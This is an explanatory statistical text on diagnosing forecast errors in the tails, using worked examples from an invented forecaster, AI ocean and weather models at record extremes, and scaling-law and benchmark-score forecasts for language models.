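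This is why the analyst should rank the days by forecast before looking for a cause. Meteorologists give similar advice about rank histograms, which check whether the spread of a set of forecasts is right. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (2022) quotes an earlier study that strongly advised against grouping cases by observation when drawing these histograms.

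Suppose the invented forecaster's 400 days, ranked by forecast, look like this:

| Tail, ranked by forecast | Mean error | Standard deviation | Error variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | +0.4 | 6.8 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| Highest tenth | +0.4 | 4.1 | 16.8 | 17.0 |

The mean errors of −2.6 and +3.4 that regression to the mean had produced are gone. Both tails now show only the small overall bias of 0.4, which accounts for at most 1% of the mean squared error. The variance ratio has barely changed, from 3.1 to 2.8. If the errors are roughly normal within each tail, the Brown-Forsythe test gives a p-value of about 0.006 and the test on squared deviations about 0.01, so the difference in variance is probably real. The low forecasts therefore need wider 95% intervals, about ±13 points compared with ±8 for the high forecasts, but no separate bias correction.

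### Noisier outcomes and scarce training data

Part of any forecast error is noise, which remains even when the forecast is the true conditional mean. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) examines why a model predicts less accurately for one group of people than for another, and its method also applies to tails. The method splits each group's expected squared error into noise, squared bias and variance. Here, "variance" means how much the forecast for the same case would vary across training sets, not how much the errors vary within a tail.

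If noise differs between two groups, a model with the same inputs can have equal expected errors in both only if it does worse than the best possible forecast in at least one. Noise is hard to estimate directly, but it is the same for every model that uses the same inputs, so it cancels when the analyst compares two models on the same days. Suppose a second model has a mean squared error of 30 on the 40 low-forecast days, compared with the first model's 46. Apart from chance, at least 16 of the first model's 46 can't have been noise.

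A shortage of training cases has a different signature. The analyst can train the model on a quarter, a half and all of the data, and plot the error in each tail. Chen and colleagues found that such learning curves follow

αn^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of training cases and δ is the level that remains with unlimited data. Suppose the error variance on the low-forecast days is 61 with a quarter of the data, 51 with half and 46 with all of it. With β = 1, the curve levels off at 41. More data of the same kind could then remove only about 5 of the 46, and the tail would still be much noisier than the other one. The estimate of δ is often unreliable, as Chen and colleagues warn, because the first term tends to dominate at realistic sample sizes. A second check is to retrain the model on resampled data and see how much its forecasts for the low-forecast days move.

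Scarce data may also show up as bias. *Pushing the Accuracy-Group Robustness Frontier with Introspective Self-play* (2023) gives a formula for ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients. For a group with n training cases, the expected squared error is

σ² + (λθ)²/(n + λ)² + σ²n/(n + λ)²,

where σ² is the noise, θ the group's true coefficient and λ the strength of the penalty. With σ² = 16, θ = 10 and λ = 5, a group with 500 training cases has an expected error of 16.04. A group with five has 41.8, of which 25 is squared bias and only 0.8 comes from the variance across training sets. The penalty has pulled the forecast towards zero, and the group's mean error is about 5. The invented forecaster has the same small mean error in both tails, so this kind of shortage is an unlikely explanation for it.

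### The limits of the scale

For test scores, a formula gives the effect of the limited room near 0% and 100%. If a test has n independent questions and the chance of a correct answer is p, the share of correct answers has a variance of

p(1 − p)/n.

The binomial noise in a test score is largest when the probability p of answering each question correctly is 0.5, and it vanishes when p is 0 or 1. On a test of 100 questions, the standard deviation is 5 points at an expected score of 50, 3 points at 90 and 1.4 points at 98. Even a forecaster that knows p exactly can't avoid this noise.

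Suppose the invented forecaster predicts the result of a daily test and the average score is 66. If the forecasts are roughly normal, the lowest tenth average about 42 and the highest tenth about 90. With 53 questions, binomial noise alone would give standard deviations of 6.8 and 4.1 in the two tails, which match the recorded values. But it would also give 6.5 in the middle of the range, where the standard deviation must be about 4.8 for the middle 80% of days because the overall figure is only 5.0. Binomial noise therefore can't be the whole explanation. The test would need at least about 96 questions for the errors in the middle to be that small, and with 100 questions the noise would account for about half of the error variance in each tail.

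A more general check is to divide each error by the standard deviation that the scale implies, using the forecast to estimate p. If binomial noise is the only cause, the scaled errors will have a variance of about 1 at every forecast level.

Transforming the scores can have a similar effect. Some models predict the log-odds of a score, ln(p/(1 − p)), and convert the result back. If the errors are small and equally variable in log-odds, their standard deviation in points is proportional to p(1 − p). Between forecasts of 42 and 90, the variance would fall by a factor of about 7, compared with 2.7 for binomial noise and 2.8 in the record. Computing the errors on the log-odds scale tests this explanation, because the asymmetry should disappear there if the transformation causes it.

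### Mixed regimes and missing inputs

Low forecasts may cover two kinds of day that the model can't tell apart. Suppose one low-forecast day in five follows an equipment failure, and the score averages 13.6 points lower on those days than on the other low-forecast days. If the errors within each kind of day have a variance of 16.8, the same as at high forecasts, mixing the two kinds adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 13.6² = 29.6, for a total variance of 46.4. Apart from the small overall bias, the forecasts would be about 11 points too high on the eight days after a failure and 3 points too low on the other 32.

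A histogram of the 40 errors would probably show this, since the two kinds of day would form separate humps. If the analyst has a record of failures, splitting the errors by it should reduce the variance within each part to about 17. If the noise were all of one kind, the variance would stay near 46 in both parts. Without such a record, the analyst has to look for other variables that might separate the errors. Chen and colleagues suggest clustering the cases and finding the clusters where errors differ most between groups, to help decide which new variables to collect. When they predicted deaths in intensive care, accuracy for cancer patients differed by up to 20% between groups.

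If none of the variables an analyst has tried explains the asymmetry, an unrecorded variable still might.

### Errors in the reference data

The recorded outcome may be wrong. If a sensor is less accurate at low values, the errors will vary more there even when the forecasts are equally good throughout. More training data won't remove this extra variation. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) separates measurement error from both the error that more learning can remove and the error that nothing can remove. On a learning curve, however, mismeasured test outcomes raise the level where the curve flattens out, just as noise does.

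A second, independent measurement can separate them. Let m₁ and m₂ be the errors of the two measurements, so that the forecast errors are

e₁ = y + m₁ − f and e₂ = y + m₂ − f.

If m₁ and m₂ are unrelated to each other and to the true forecast error y − f, the covariance of e₁ and e₂ equals the variance of y − f. The rest of the variance of e₁ comes from the first measurement. If the variance of e₁ on the low-forecast days is 46 and the covariance is 28, the first sensor accounts for the other 18. The check doesn't work if the two sensors share a fault or the forecaster used one of them as an input.

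### Low extremes in ocean forecasts

In *A Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Based Ocean State Forecasts* (November 2026), Zu, Yuan and colleagues found larger errors in one tail than in the other. They compared three AI systems (Wenhai, Skyocean and ST-base) in the northwestern Pacific. The systems issued forecasts for one to seven days ahead on 120 successive days, from January to April 2026. The tail analysis covered sea surface temperature and sea level anomaly, the height of the sea relative to its long-term average.

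They defined the tails by the reference value, meaning the measured or reconstructed state of the sea. They removed the long-term trend from 30 years of data, then estimated the 10th and 90th percentiles for each location and day of the year. Values below the 10th percentile were low extremes, and values above the 90th were high extremes. Root mean squared errors were generally higher for extremes than for all cases together, and generally higher for low extremes (cold water and low sea level) than for high ones.

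The design makes some explanations unlikely. Each place and date has its own thresholds, so the cold extremes aren't simply winter days or northern waters, and removing the trend keeps recent warming from filling the upper tail. The percentiles make a large shortage of low extremes in the training data unlikely, though the data could still be spread more thinly in one tail than in the other. All three systems tended to show the pattern, so a fault in one network is a poor explanation. But they may share a weakness, since Wenhai and Skyocean both learned from the same reconstruction of past ocean states.

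Sea level had two references, a gridded map that merges data from several satellites and the more detailed measurements of the SWOT satellite. Low extremes generally had larger errors than high ones against both, so a fault in only one reference probably isn't the cause. Temperature had only one reference, so measurement error could still be the cause there. The second measurement also has to be independent of the model's data. Skyocean used the gridded sea-level map in training and as an input, and its errors for extremes were substantially larger against SWOT.

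The study doesn't split the tail errors into bias and variance, so the asymmetry may come entirely from bias. For temperature, suppose regression to the mean makes forecasts too high by r in the cold tail and too low by r in the warm tail, and the system also forecasts too high by w everywhere. The squared biases are then (r + w)² and (r − w)², so the cold tail's is larger by 4rw. All three systems did forecast temperatures that were too high on average, although that result includes water down to 644 metres and may not hold at the surface. Sea level forecasts were too low on average, which by the same reasoning should have made errors larger at high extremes. The errors were larger at low extremes, so something else probably caused them.

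A missing input could plausibly explain why temperature errors vary more in one tail. Wenhai uses weather forecasts for the whole period, ST-base uses only past weather, and Skyocean uses no weather data. The systems' errors differed more for cold extremes than for warm ones, which would make sense if cold extremes depend more on the weather. But the systems also differ in their networks, resolution and other inputs.

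Nor does the design exclude an effect of the sorting, because it selects extremes by the reference value. If temperature anomalies have a longer tail on the cold side, errors of constant variance would vary more among the cold extremes. The selection also makes the tail errors unsafe for ranking the three systems. *Vernier* (2026), which presents a weather model, avoids this with a threshold-weighted absolute error, the version of the threshold-weighted score for single-number forecasts. For a threshold t in the upper tail, this is

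|max(f, t) − max(y, t)|,

which is zero when both forecast and outcome are below t.

The researchers could test whether the variance of the ocean forecasts' errors truly differs between the two tails. They would select the cases where the forecast was unusually low or unusually high for the place and date, and report the mean and variance of the errors in each group. Neighbouring points in the ocean share the same cold spell, often for weeks, so a bootstrap would have to resample blocks of days across the whole region. Four months may contain too few separate cold spells for a precise answer.

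## AI weather models at hot and cold extremes

In April 2026, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reported in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that leading AI weather models underpredict record heat, cold and wind, and that the shortfall grows with the margin by which the record is broken. They concluded that the models have a structural problem with weather beyond their training data. Two papers from October 2026 dispute this, partly because Zhang and colleagues selected most of their cases by outcome.

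### How the models learn and why their forecasts are smooth

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model. In training, the network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state a few hours later, often six. To forecast ten days ahead, it uses each prediction as the input for the next.

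Many models that issue a single forecast minimise squared error, so their forecasts tend toward the average of the possible outcomes. Those outcomes differ little one day ahead but widely at ten days. If a cold front could arrive on either Tuesday or Thursday, the average is a mild cooling on both days, which is less extreme than either possibility.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, counted how often forecasts for land areas in 2020 went beyond the local record for the month. FuXi, an AI model, predicted 694 cold records two days ahead but only 19 ten days ahead. The counts were 1,066 and 914 for HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it doesn't average the possibilities. The choice of loss function can make a large difference.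 Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, cite an experiment in which changing only the loss of GraphCast, another AI model, improved its effective resolution from 1,250 to 160 kilometres.

An ideal mean forecast would also predict too few records. If temperatures are normally distributed and the forecasts have an R² of 0.9, the forecasts exceed the mean by more than three standard deviations of temperature 58% as often as the outcomes do. With an R² of 0.5, the figure is below 1%. GraphCast's two-day forecasts contained about half as many heat records as ERA5 (3,888 against 7,754), which is roughly what an R² just under 0.9 would produce. The low count makes the forecasts less useful for warnings, but it isn't evidence that the model learned badly.

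### A pull towards an earlier climate

Training on past data could cause a different problem, because the climate has warmed since most of the data were collected. In *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, Landsberg and Barnes (2025) compared two AI weather models, FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather, with ERA5 over all land except Antarctica and Greenland. The comparison covered five winters (December to February), from December 2020 to February 2025. FourCastNet's training data ended in 2015 and Pangu-Weather's in 2017.

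On average, FourCastNet's forecasts were too cold by 0.35 °C two days ahead and 0.45 °C nine days ahead, and Pangu's were too cold by 0.26 °C and 0.07 °C. The forecasts most resembled the climate of 15 to 20 years earlier, or 20 to 25 years earlier in the eastern United States. These averages include every day, so selecting extremes can't have produced the cold bias.

The cause is less certain. The forecasts started from the US weather service's analysis of current conditions, not from ERA5, and an offset between the two datasets could account for part of the error. Pangu's bias also shrank as the forecast went on, which would be unexpected if the model pulled the weather towards an older climate at every step. The best evidence for such a pull comes from an experiment that Landsberg and Barnes summarise. Rackow and colleagues ran three AI models in the climates of 1955, 2023 and a warmer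 2049. The forecasts were generally too warm for 1955, slightly too cold for 2023 and much too cold for 2049, as expected if the models pull the weather towards their training climate.

Landsberg and Barnes then looked at the tails of the nine-day forecasts, defined as the coldest and hottest tenths of forecast temperatures:

| Model | Mean error, all days (°C) | Coldest tenth | Hottest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
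| FourCastNet | +0.45 | About 0 | +0.91 |
| Pangu-Weather | +0.07 | −0.12 | +0.34 |

They suggest that the models were trained on too few examples of modern heat. The training data contained two to three times as many temperatures at or below the 10th percentile of recent winters as at or above the 90th.

The strength of this evidence depends on how the paper compared the tails, which it doesn't specify. If it compared each hot forecast with the temperature on the same day, it grouped cases by the forecast, which is known in advance, and +0.91 °C would be a real conditional bias. But it may have compared the hottest tenth of forecasts with the hottest tenth of outcomes, which can fall on different days. Smooth forecasts would then look too cool in the hot tail and too warm in the cold tail even if they were calibrated. For FourCastNet, a uniform cold bias of 0.45 °C plus a narrowing of 0.45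 °C at each end would give errors of 0 in the cold tail and +0.90 °C in the hot tail, almost exactly the reported values. The same calculation for Pangu, with a narrowing of 0.23 °C, gives −0.16 and +0.30 °C. If the tails were compared this way, the errors don't require the models to have any particular weakness in heat.

A third model, ACE2, had the opposite pattern. It simulates the climate over decades instead of forecasting particular days, so only the distributions can be compared. It was 0.35 °C too cold in the winters of 1996 to 2010, and its bias was larger in the cold tail, which had warmed fastest over much of the Northern Hemisphere. Its training data left out those years but included the warmer years 2011 to 2019, so ACE2 didn't have to extrapolate to a warmer climate. Its cold bias looks more like a pull towards the average of its training data.

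### Errors that grow with the extreme

Zhang and colleagues tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi against HRES. They defined a record as a value beyond the ERA5 extreme from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and calendar month. Their main test year, 2020, contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of which belonged to the same weather events.

Across all cases on land, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times. For record-breaking temperatures, HRES had the smaller root mean squared error at almost every lead time, and the results for 2018 were similar. The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken, mainly because of bias. Zhang and colleagues wrote that the models behaved as if their predictions had a soft upper limit.

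This comparison selects cases by outcome, so regression to the mean makes even a calibrated forecast's errors (outcome minus forecast) rise with the outcome, with a slope of 1 − R². Van Velthoven and colleagues prove a related result for any distribution. Among cases with the same forecast information, the average shortfall never shrinks as the threshold rises, because raising the threshold removes the mildest selected outcomes and leaves the forecast unchanged. Real curves combine many places and dates and may not follow this pattern exactly, but a steady rise in error is not evidence of an upper limit on the model's forecasts.

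Garg and colleagues tested ten AI models on four events: the Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021, the European heatwave of July 2023, the Texas freeze of February 2021 and the North American winter storm of December 2022. They selected places where the ERA5 temperature was more than two standard deviations above the local norm for the time of year in the heatwaves, or more than two below it in the cold events. They then regressed the forecast bias on how far the temperature departed from the norm. Five days ahead, the forecasts underestimated each additional standard deviation of heat by at most about 0.28 standard deviations, and each additional standard deviation of cold by 0.34 to 0.56. ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, had a slope near zero in the Pacific Northwest heatwave but 0.44 in both cold events.

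Garg and colleagues interpret the slopes as evidence of a limit on prediction outside the training data, and suggest that ERA5 contains too few examples of the processes behind cold outbreaks. But they too selected the cases by outcome, and even ideal forecasts with an R² between 0.44 and 0.66 would have slopes of 0.34 to 0.56. Such values are plausible five days ahead. The warm-cold difference may therefore mean only that the two cold events were harder to forecast than the two heatwaves. The study included no physics-based model, which might have shown similar slopes.

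Four events, each with only one forecast start date, are also a very small sample. Thousands of neighbouring grid points in a heatwave share the same forecast error, so AIFS's slope near zero could be due to chance. Other case studies ranked the events differently. Zhang and colleagues reported in a conference presentation that AI models forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well but did worse than HRES on the Pacific Northwest heatwave.

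A better test of the asymmetry would group many hot and cold spells by the forecast or by the weather pattern. Magnusson (2025), in *Machine Learning in NWP*, gives an example in which ECMWF mapped the temperature bias of 36-hour forecasts in winter 2024–25 separately for days with cyclonic flow (as around low pressure) and anticyclonic flow (as around high pressure). The pattern isn't strictly known in advance, but choosing days by it doesn't directly select unusually large temperature errors. Magnusson concludes that AIFS reduces the physics-based model's conditional biases but misses the magnitude of some types of extreme.

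### Why HRES did better on records

Selecting record-breaking events explains why errors grow with the margin by which a record is broken, but the same selection applied to HRES, and its errors grew less. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) that the comparison is unfair because HRES is a single simulation, which doesn't shrink towards the mean as the AI forecasts do.

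This can't be the whole explanation. Write the outcome as y = m + e, where m is the ideal mean forecast, and an ideal simulation as x = m + e′, where e′ is an independent draw from the same distribution as e. Choosing record outcomes selects large values of e, but e′ still averages zero. On average, the simulation falls short of the records by as much as m does, and the scatter in e′ makes its mean squared error larger. If the errors are symmetric, the simulation also lies above m only about half the time. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES lay above the mean of ECMWF's ensemble (a set of simulations with slightly different starting conditions) in more than 80% of the heat records of 2022. So HRES must have had some other advantage on records, such as better information, a tendency to predict extremes, or reference data that resemble its own forecasts.

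The reference data turn out to matter a lot. Zhang and colleagues mainly scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own starting fields, known as HRES-fc0. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, with a common reference for all models. The table gives root mean squared errors in °C two days ahead, for places and times where ERA5 contained a heat record:

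| Model | Errors measured against ERA5 | Errors measured against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 |

The ranking reverses between the two columns, even though the forecasts and cases are the same. The two datasets also differ in which events were records. Only 2,548 of ERA5's 7,754 heat records were also records in HRES-fc0.

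Zhang and colleagues had anticipated both objections. They ran a second test on cases where the forecast went beyond the record, which avoids selection by outcome, and HRES still did better. HRES also did better than versions of GraphCast and Pangu built for operational use when they used HRES-fc0 as the common reference. However, Van Velthoven and colleagues examined heat records that both HRES and a given AI model had predicted. The AI model had the smaller error against ERA5 in all three pairs, while HRES had the smaller error against HRES-fc0. Selection alone therefore can't explain the temperature result, but the result doesn't show that physics-based models are generally better at record heat.

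HRES's advantage is more persistent on wind, where it had the smallest errors on observed records with every combination of references. This may partly be the same advantage that Lerch and colleagues' extremist had, because HRES predicted 4,438 wind records two days ahead, while ERA5 contained only 2,676, and only about a quarter of HRES's predictions matched records in ERA5. Where HRES and an AI model had both predicted a wind record, the AI model was more accurate against ERA5. But HRES-fc0 contained 5,096 wind records. Against that reference, HRES predicted slightly too few records, and the AI models predicted far too few, with 1,096 to 1,344.

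Another way to compare models is to recalibrate them all in the same way, then measure how much their forecasts reveal about extremes. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) converted each model's 2020 forecasts into probability distributions and applied the threshold-weighted score to all cases. Their conversion method assumes only that a higher forecast should never imply lower outcomes, like the pool-adjacent-violators method for averages. GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings, even with thresholds at record levels, so the smooth forecasts still contained useful information about extremes. However, the team fitted the recalibration to the same data they used for evaluation, and a forecaster who had to fit it on earlier years would gain less.

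### Forecasts that give probabilities

Newer AI models issue an ensemble of perhaps 50 possible forecasts. Even if the average stays below the record, some forecasts can exceed it, and the share that do estimates the probability of a new record. Physics World (2026) reported that Zhang and Engelke, who worked on the April study, suspected that these models would have similar trouble extrapolating.

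Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI weather models (ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini) against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. They took the thresholds from ERA5 records for 1979 to 2021, so these were known in advance, and they scored every case. The table shows how much the AI ensembles reduced the threshold-weighted score relative to ECMWF's. The last column gives results for a threshold raised by two standard deviations of the local yearly extremes for that month.

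| Records | Lead time | Reduction at the old record | Reduction two standard deviations beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 2 days | 18–34% | 55–62% |
| Heat | 10 days | 2–10% | 26–46% |
| Cold | 2 days | 34–41% | 20–42% |

The selection objection doesn't apply to these results, which contradict the idea that AI models generally fail when conditions exceed the previous record. For wind, three of the four models beat the physics-based ensemble at that record, but two of them lost their advantage at the highest thresholds and longer lead times.

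The AI models' growing advantage for heat should be interpreted more cautiously. Only 28 combinations of place and time exceeded the highest heat threshold in the table, and some may belong to the same heatwave. Two days ahead, ECMWF's ensemble predicted such extremes 8.3 times as often as they occurred, so the AI models gained mostly by avoiding false alarms. Even at the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases in which no record occurred. Avoiding false alarms is a skill, but a different one from predicting the extremes that do occur. Part of the gain may also come from basing the thresholds on ERA5, whose climate differs somewhat from that of ECMWF's current model. When scored against HRES-fc0, three of the four AI models generally did worse than ECMWF's ensemble at the old heat record, though they mostly did better at higher thresholds.

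Wessel and colleagues made a similar comparison on a finer grid, also for 2022, with heat records from 1979 to 2017 and HRES-fc0 as the reference. They tested WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, an operational version of GenCast. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if a record occurred, 0 if it didn't). For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score for records was 24% lower than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% lower. Correcting the physics-based ensemble with a regression fitted to 2018 and 2019 lowered its score by 14%, so part of its disadvantage was a correctable error.

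The AI models' probabilities were also close to the observed frequencies. For every 100 records implied by the WeatherNext 2 forecasts, 97 occurred. The figure was about 95 for WeatherGen and 148 for the physics-based ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, against 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. This last measure selects by outcome, because it includes only cases where a record occurred. Even with a perfect 50-member ensemble, the observed temperature would be hotter than every member in one case in 51 overall, and more often among records. An ensemble with too much spread would have fewer such misses. The measure is therefore useful only alongside scores that include every case.

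Wessel and colleagues found much less consistent results when they used ERA5 as the reference. At times when it was night over most land, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records. They therefore also checked the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, defining records from each station's own history. WeatherNext 2 lowered the Brier score by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days, and WeatherGen lowered it by 7% and 16%. Both reference datasets incorporate station data, so the stations aren't fully independent of them, but neither AI model had trained directly on the station measurements.

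These findings revise the April conclusion for heat and, less firmly, for cold. They don't prove that the networks can extrapolate, because a new record in one place may resemble weather from other places in the training data.

### Giving extremes more weight in training

One possible remedy for weak extremes is to change the training loss. Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Operational Data-Driven Regional Weather Forecasting*, did this for HRRRCast, an AI model that forecasts storms over the United States on a 3-kilometre grid. More than 90% of its training cases had little or no rain or storm activity, so heavy storms had little influence on the ordinary squared error. For hourly rainfall and radar reflectivity, a measure of storm intensity, they multiplied the squared error by a weight that rises smoothly from 1 for common values to 3 for values far above average. They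 kept ordinary squared error for all other variables, including temperature.

Weights that depend on the outcome change the target of the forecast. For a single-number forecast, the average of w(y)·(y − f)² is smallest at

f = E[w(y)·y] / E[w(y)],

which is above the mean when w rises with y. Suppose there is a 10% chance of 10 millimetres of rain and otherwise none. The mean is 1 millimetre, but a weight of 3 on the rainy outcome raises the best forecast to 2.5, and a weight of 5 raises it to 3.6. With a weight of 800, the highest that Carpenter and colleagues mention from other rainfall models, the best forecast is 9.9 millimetres. HRRRCast generates its forecasts by gradually removing random noise, so the formula doesn't give the exact size of its shift.

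Carpenter and colleagues tuned the weights on a 6-kilometre version of the model. Their score compared the share of each neighbourhood above a threshold in the forecast and in the observations, which penalises both false alarms and misses. Weighting improved this score for both rain and reflectivity, especially after the first few hours. A maximum weight of 3 generally worked best for reflectivity. Raising it to 5 brought little further gain for rain and distorted the overall distribution of forecast reflectivity more. An earlier version without a maximum weight produced unrealistically intense storms.

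The remedy only partly worked. In the final 3-kilometre model, single forecasts of rain above 11.5 millimetres an hour still got much worse after the first few hours, and the ensemble predicted too little rain on average from late July to early October 2026. Carpenter and colleagues also trained a separate ensemble with the continuous ranked probability score. Its spread matched its errors better for most variables but was still too narrow for rain and reflectivity.

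For temperature, the same kind of weighting would push forecasts away from normal temperatures at both the hot and cold extremes, so a test would have to include the days when a model predicted a record that didn't occur.

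## Forecasts about AI systems and forecasts made by language models

Training a large language model is expensive, so developers try to use smaller models or the first part of the training run to predict how well the finished model will perform. They usually rely on scaling laws, which relate performance to quantities such as model size and training data. The diagnostics used for weather forecasts also apply to these predictions, but the errors come in groups that are easy to overlook.

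### Forecasting benchmark scores during training

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and it usually falls smoothly during training. Accuracy on particular tasks is less regular, and on some tasks it levels off or even falls. A common method fits an S-shaped logistic curve for each task, which converts the model's average loss into an accuracy. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replaced these curves with a neural network called NeuNeu. It uses three kinds of information about a training run:

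- the model's accuracy on the task at earlier checkpoints (saved versions of the model),
- the amount of computation between checkpoints, and from the last one to the point being forecast,
- the probabilities that the latest checkpoint gives to 256,000 pieces of held-out text.

NeuNeu forecasts five quantiles of the later accuracy and learns by minimizing pinball loss. The median serves as the single-number forecast.

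The researchers trained NeuNeu on 144 training runs, which covered six model sizes (90 million to 1 billion parameters) and 24 datasets. They then tested it on 18 other runs. Six repeated earlier settings with a new random seed, six used a dataset that was not in the 144 runs, and six came from other model families, with up to 12 billion parameters. NeuNeu used the first fifth of each run to forecast the rest.

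NeuNeu's mean absolute error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the logistic curves. The logistic curves had the advantage of using the true future loss, which no real forecaster would have, but only NeuNeu used the run's own early accuracies. Hu and colleagues attribute about 90% of the improvement to replacing the fixed curve with a network that uses those accuracies. A fairer baseline would shift each logistic curve by its average error over the first fifth of the run.

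### What the average error leaves unchecked

A mean absolute error has no sign, so it can't show whether the forecasts are biased. Since NeuNeu forecasts medians, the natural check for bias is whether about half the observed accuracies fall at or below the forecast.

The average also does not show whether errors persist through a training run. They probably do, because the same model answers the same questions at every checkpoint. If accuracy that is 3 points above the forecast halfway through training usually stays 3 points above it until the end, the developer can correct the forecast at the halfway point.

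The average also hides large differences between benchmarks. These are mean absolute errors in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Constant forecast (training average) | Logistic curve | NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.9 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

NeuNeu removes more than 90% of the constant forecast's error on HellaSwag but only a quarter of it on BoolQ. MMLU is an exam whose 57 subjects each count as a task, so it makes up 57 of the 66 tasks in the headline average. Giving the ten benchmarks equal weight changes the result very little, to 1.8 points against 3.6. MMLU's large share matters more for a separate test in which the researchers withheld 13 randomly chosen tasks from training. On average, about 11 of those 13 would be MMLU subjects, so this was probably mostly a test on new subjects from an exam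 already represented in training.

NeuNeu's 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the accuracies, which is close to the target. But this too is an average, and coverage could be much worse when a model is learning the task, which is when coverage matters. A model that is still guessing on a four-option test scores about 25%, apart from binomial noise, so a narrow interval is enough. Once the model starts to learn, the interval has to be wider because nobody knows how fast accuracy will rise. If half the accuracies were near chance and the intervals covered 90% of those, they would cover only about 65% of the rest.

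The logistic curves show why the sign of an error is worth reporting. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the curve's forecasts were too high for a model with 150 million parameters and too low for one with 1 billion. These errors would partly cancel in a mean. Sorting by outcome can't have produced this pattern, because model size is known in advance. The curve may be too flat, which would make its error depend on the loss. Or it may lack an input, since a larger model may be more accurate than a smaller one with the same loss. Comparing the two models at checkpoints with equal loss would help distinguish these explanations, but two runs on one task are very little evidence for either.

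### Scaling-law residuals by group

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, report the signs. They studied looped language models, which pass text through the same block of layers several times instead of using new layers each time. They fitted one scaling law with six parameters to the final losses of 116 models and tabulated the residuals (actual minus predicted loss) by the number of passes:

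| Passes through the block | Runs | Mean residual | Root mean squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary model) | 29 | −0.001 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 29 | +0.004 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 29 | −0.006 | 0.011 |
| 8 | 29 | +0.001 | 0.010 |

The law predicts slightly too much loss for models with four passes. If the 29 runs were independent, the t-statistic for that group would be about −3.5. But the runs come from only six computing budgets, and if runs with the same budget shared the same error, t would be about −1.6. The bias is small compared with the difference in loss between four-pass models and ordinary ones, which have a loss 0.05 to 0.08 lower. These residuals come from the runs used to fit the law, not from new runs.

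R² would have been a poor guide to the fit. Most of the variation in loss comes from the computing budget, so a law can miss the differences between designs and still have a high R². The chosen law had an R² of 0.997. A version that treats every extra pass as equal to a new set of layers had an R² of 0.955, even though it predicts the same best loss for all four designs at a given budget and matches none of them. Its typical error is about 0.04, four times that of the chosen law.

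Grouping also helped to locate a fault in a second experiment, in which the learning signal reached only the later passes through the block. There, the law underestimated the loss of models with two passes. Refitting the law without those models raised R² from 0.983 to 0.996. The main estimate, an exponent for how much each extra pass is worth, changed only slightly, from 0.380 to 0.373, so the bias did not affect the study's conclusion.

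A systematic pattern in the residuals can also lead researchers to a better formula. The widely used Chinchilla law adds one term for model size and another for data, so it predicts that more data brings the same improvement at every model size. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 models and found that this law's predictions were systematically too high or too low, particularly for small and large amounts of data. They proposed Farseer, a law in which the effect of data depends on model size. On six test cases outside the fitted grid, including a model with 25.1 billion parameters, Farseer's average relative error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the Chinchilla law.

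The researchers describe Farseer's residuals as nearly patternless white noise, but they first subtracted the average residual at each model size, so this check could not have found a bias that varies with size. The spread of the residuals also shrank from about 0.002 to 0.0004 as models grew, so error bars of a single width would be far too wide for the large models.

### Thousands of curves from 144 runs

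NeuNeu's training data contain 9,504 accuracy curves, 66 for each of the 144 runs. The curves from one run are not separate pieces of evidence, because a run that goes badly can lower the accuracy on every task. If the errors on any two tasks in the same run have a correlation of 0.2, the average over 66 tasks is worth about

66 / (1 + 65 × 0.2) = 4.7

independent tasks.

Scores on different benchmarks are related. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. In the parts of the table with no missing scores, two underlying factors explained over 90% of the variation between models. A good forecaster's errors may be less closely related than the scores, because the forecaster already accounts for some of what the benchmarks share. An analyst has to check whether this is true.

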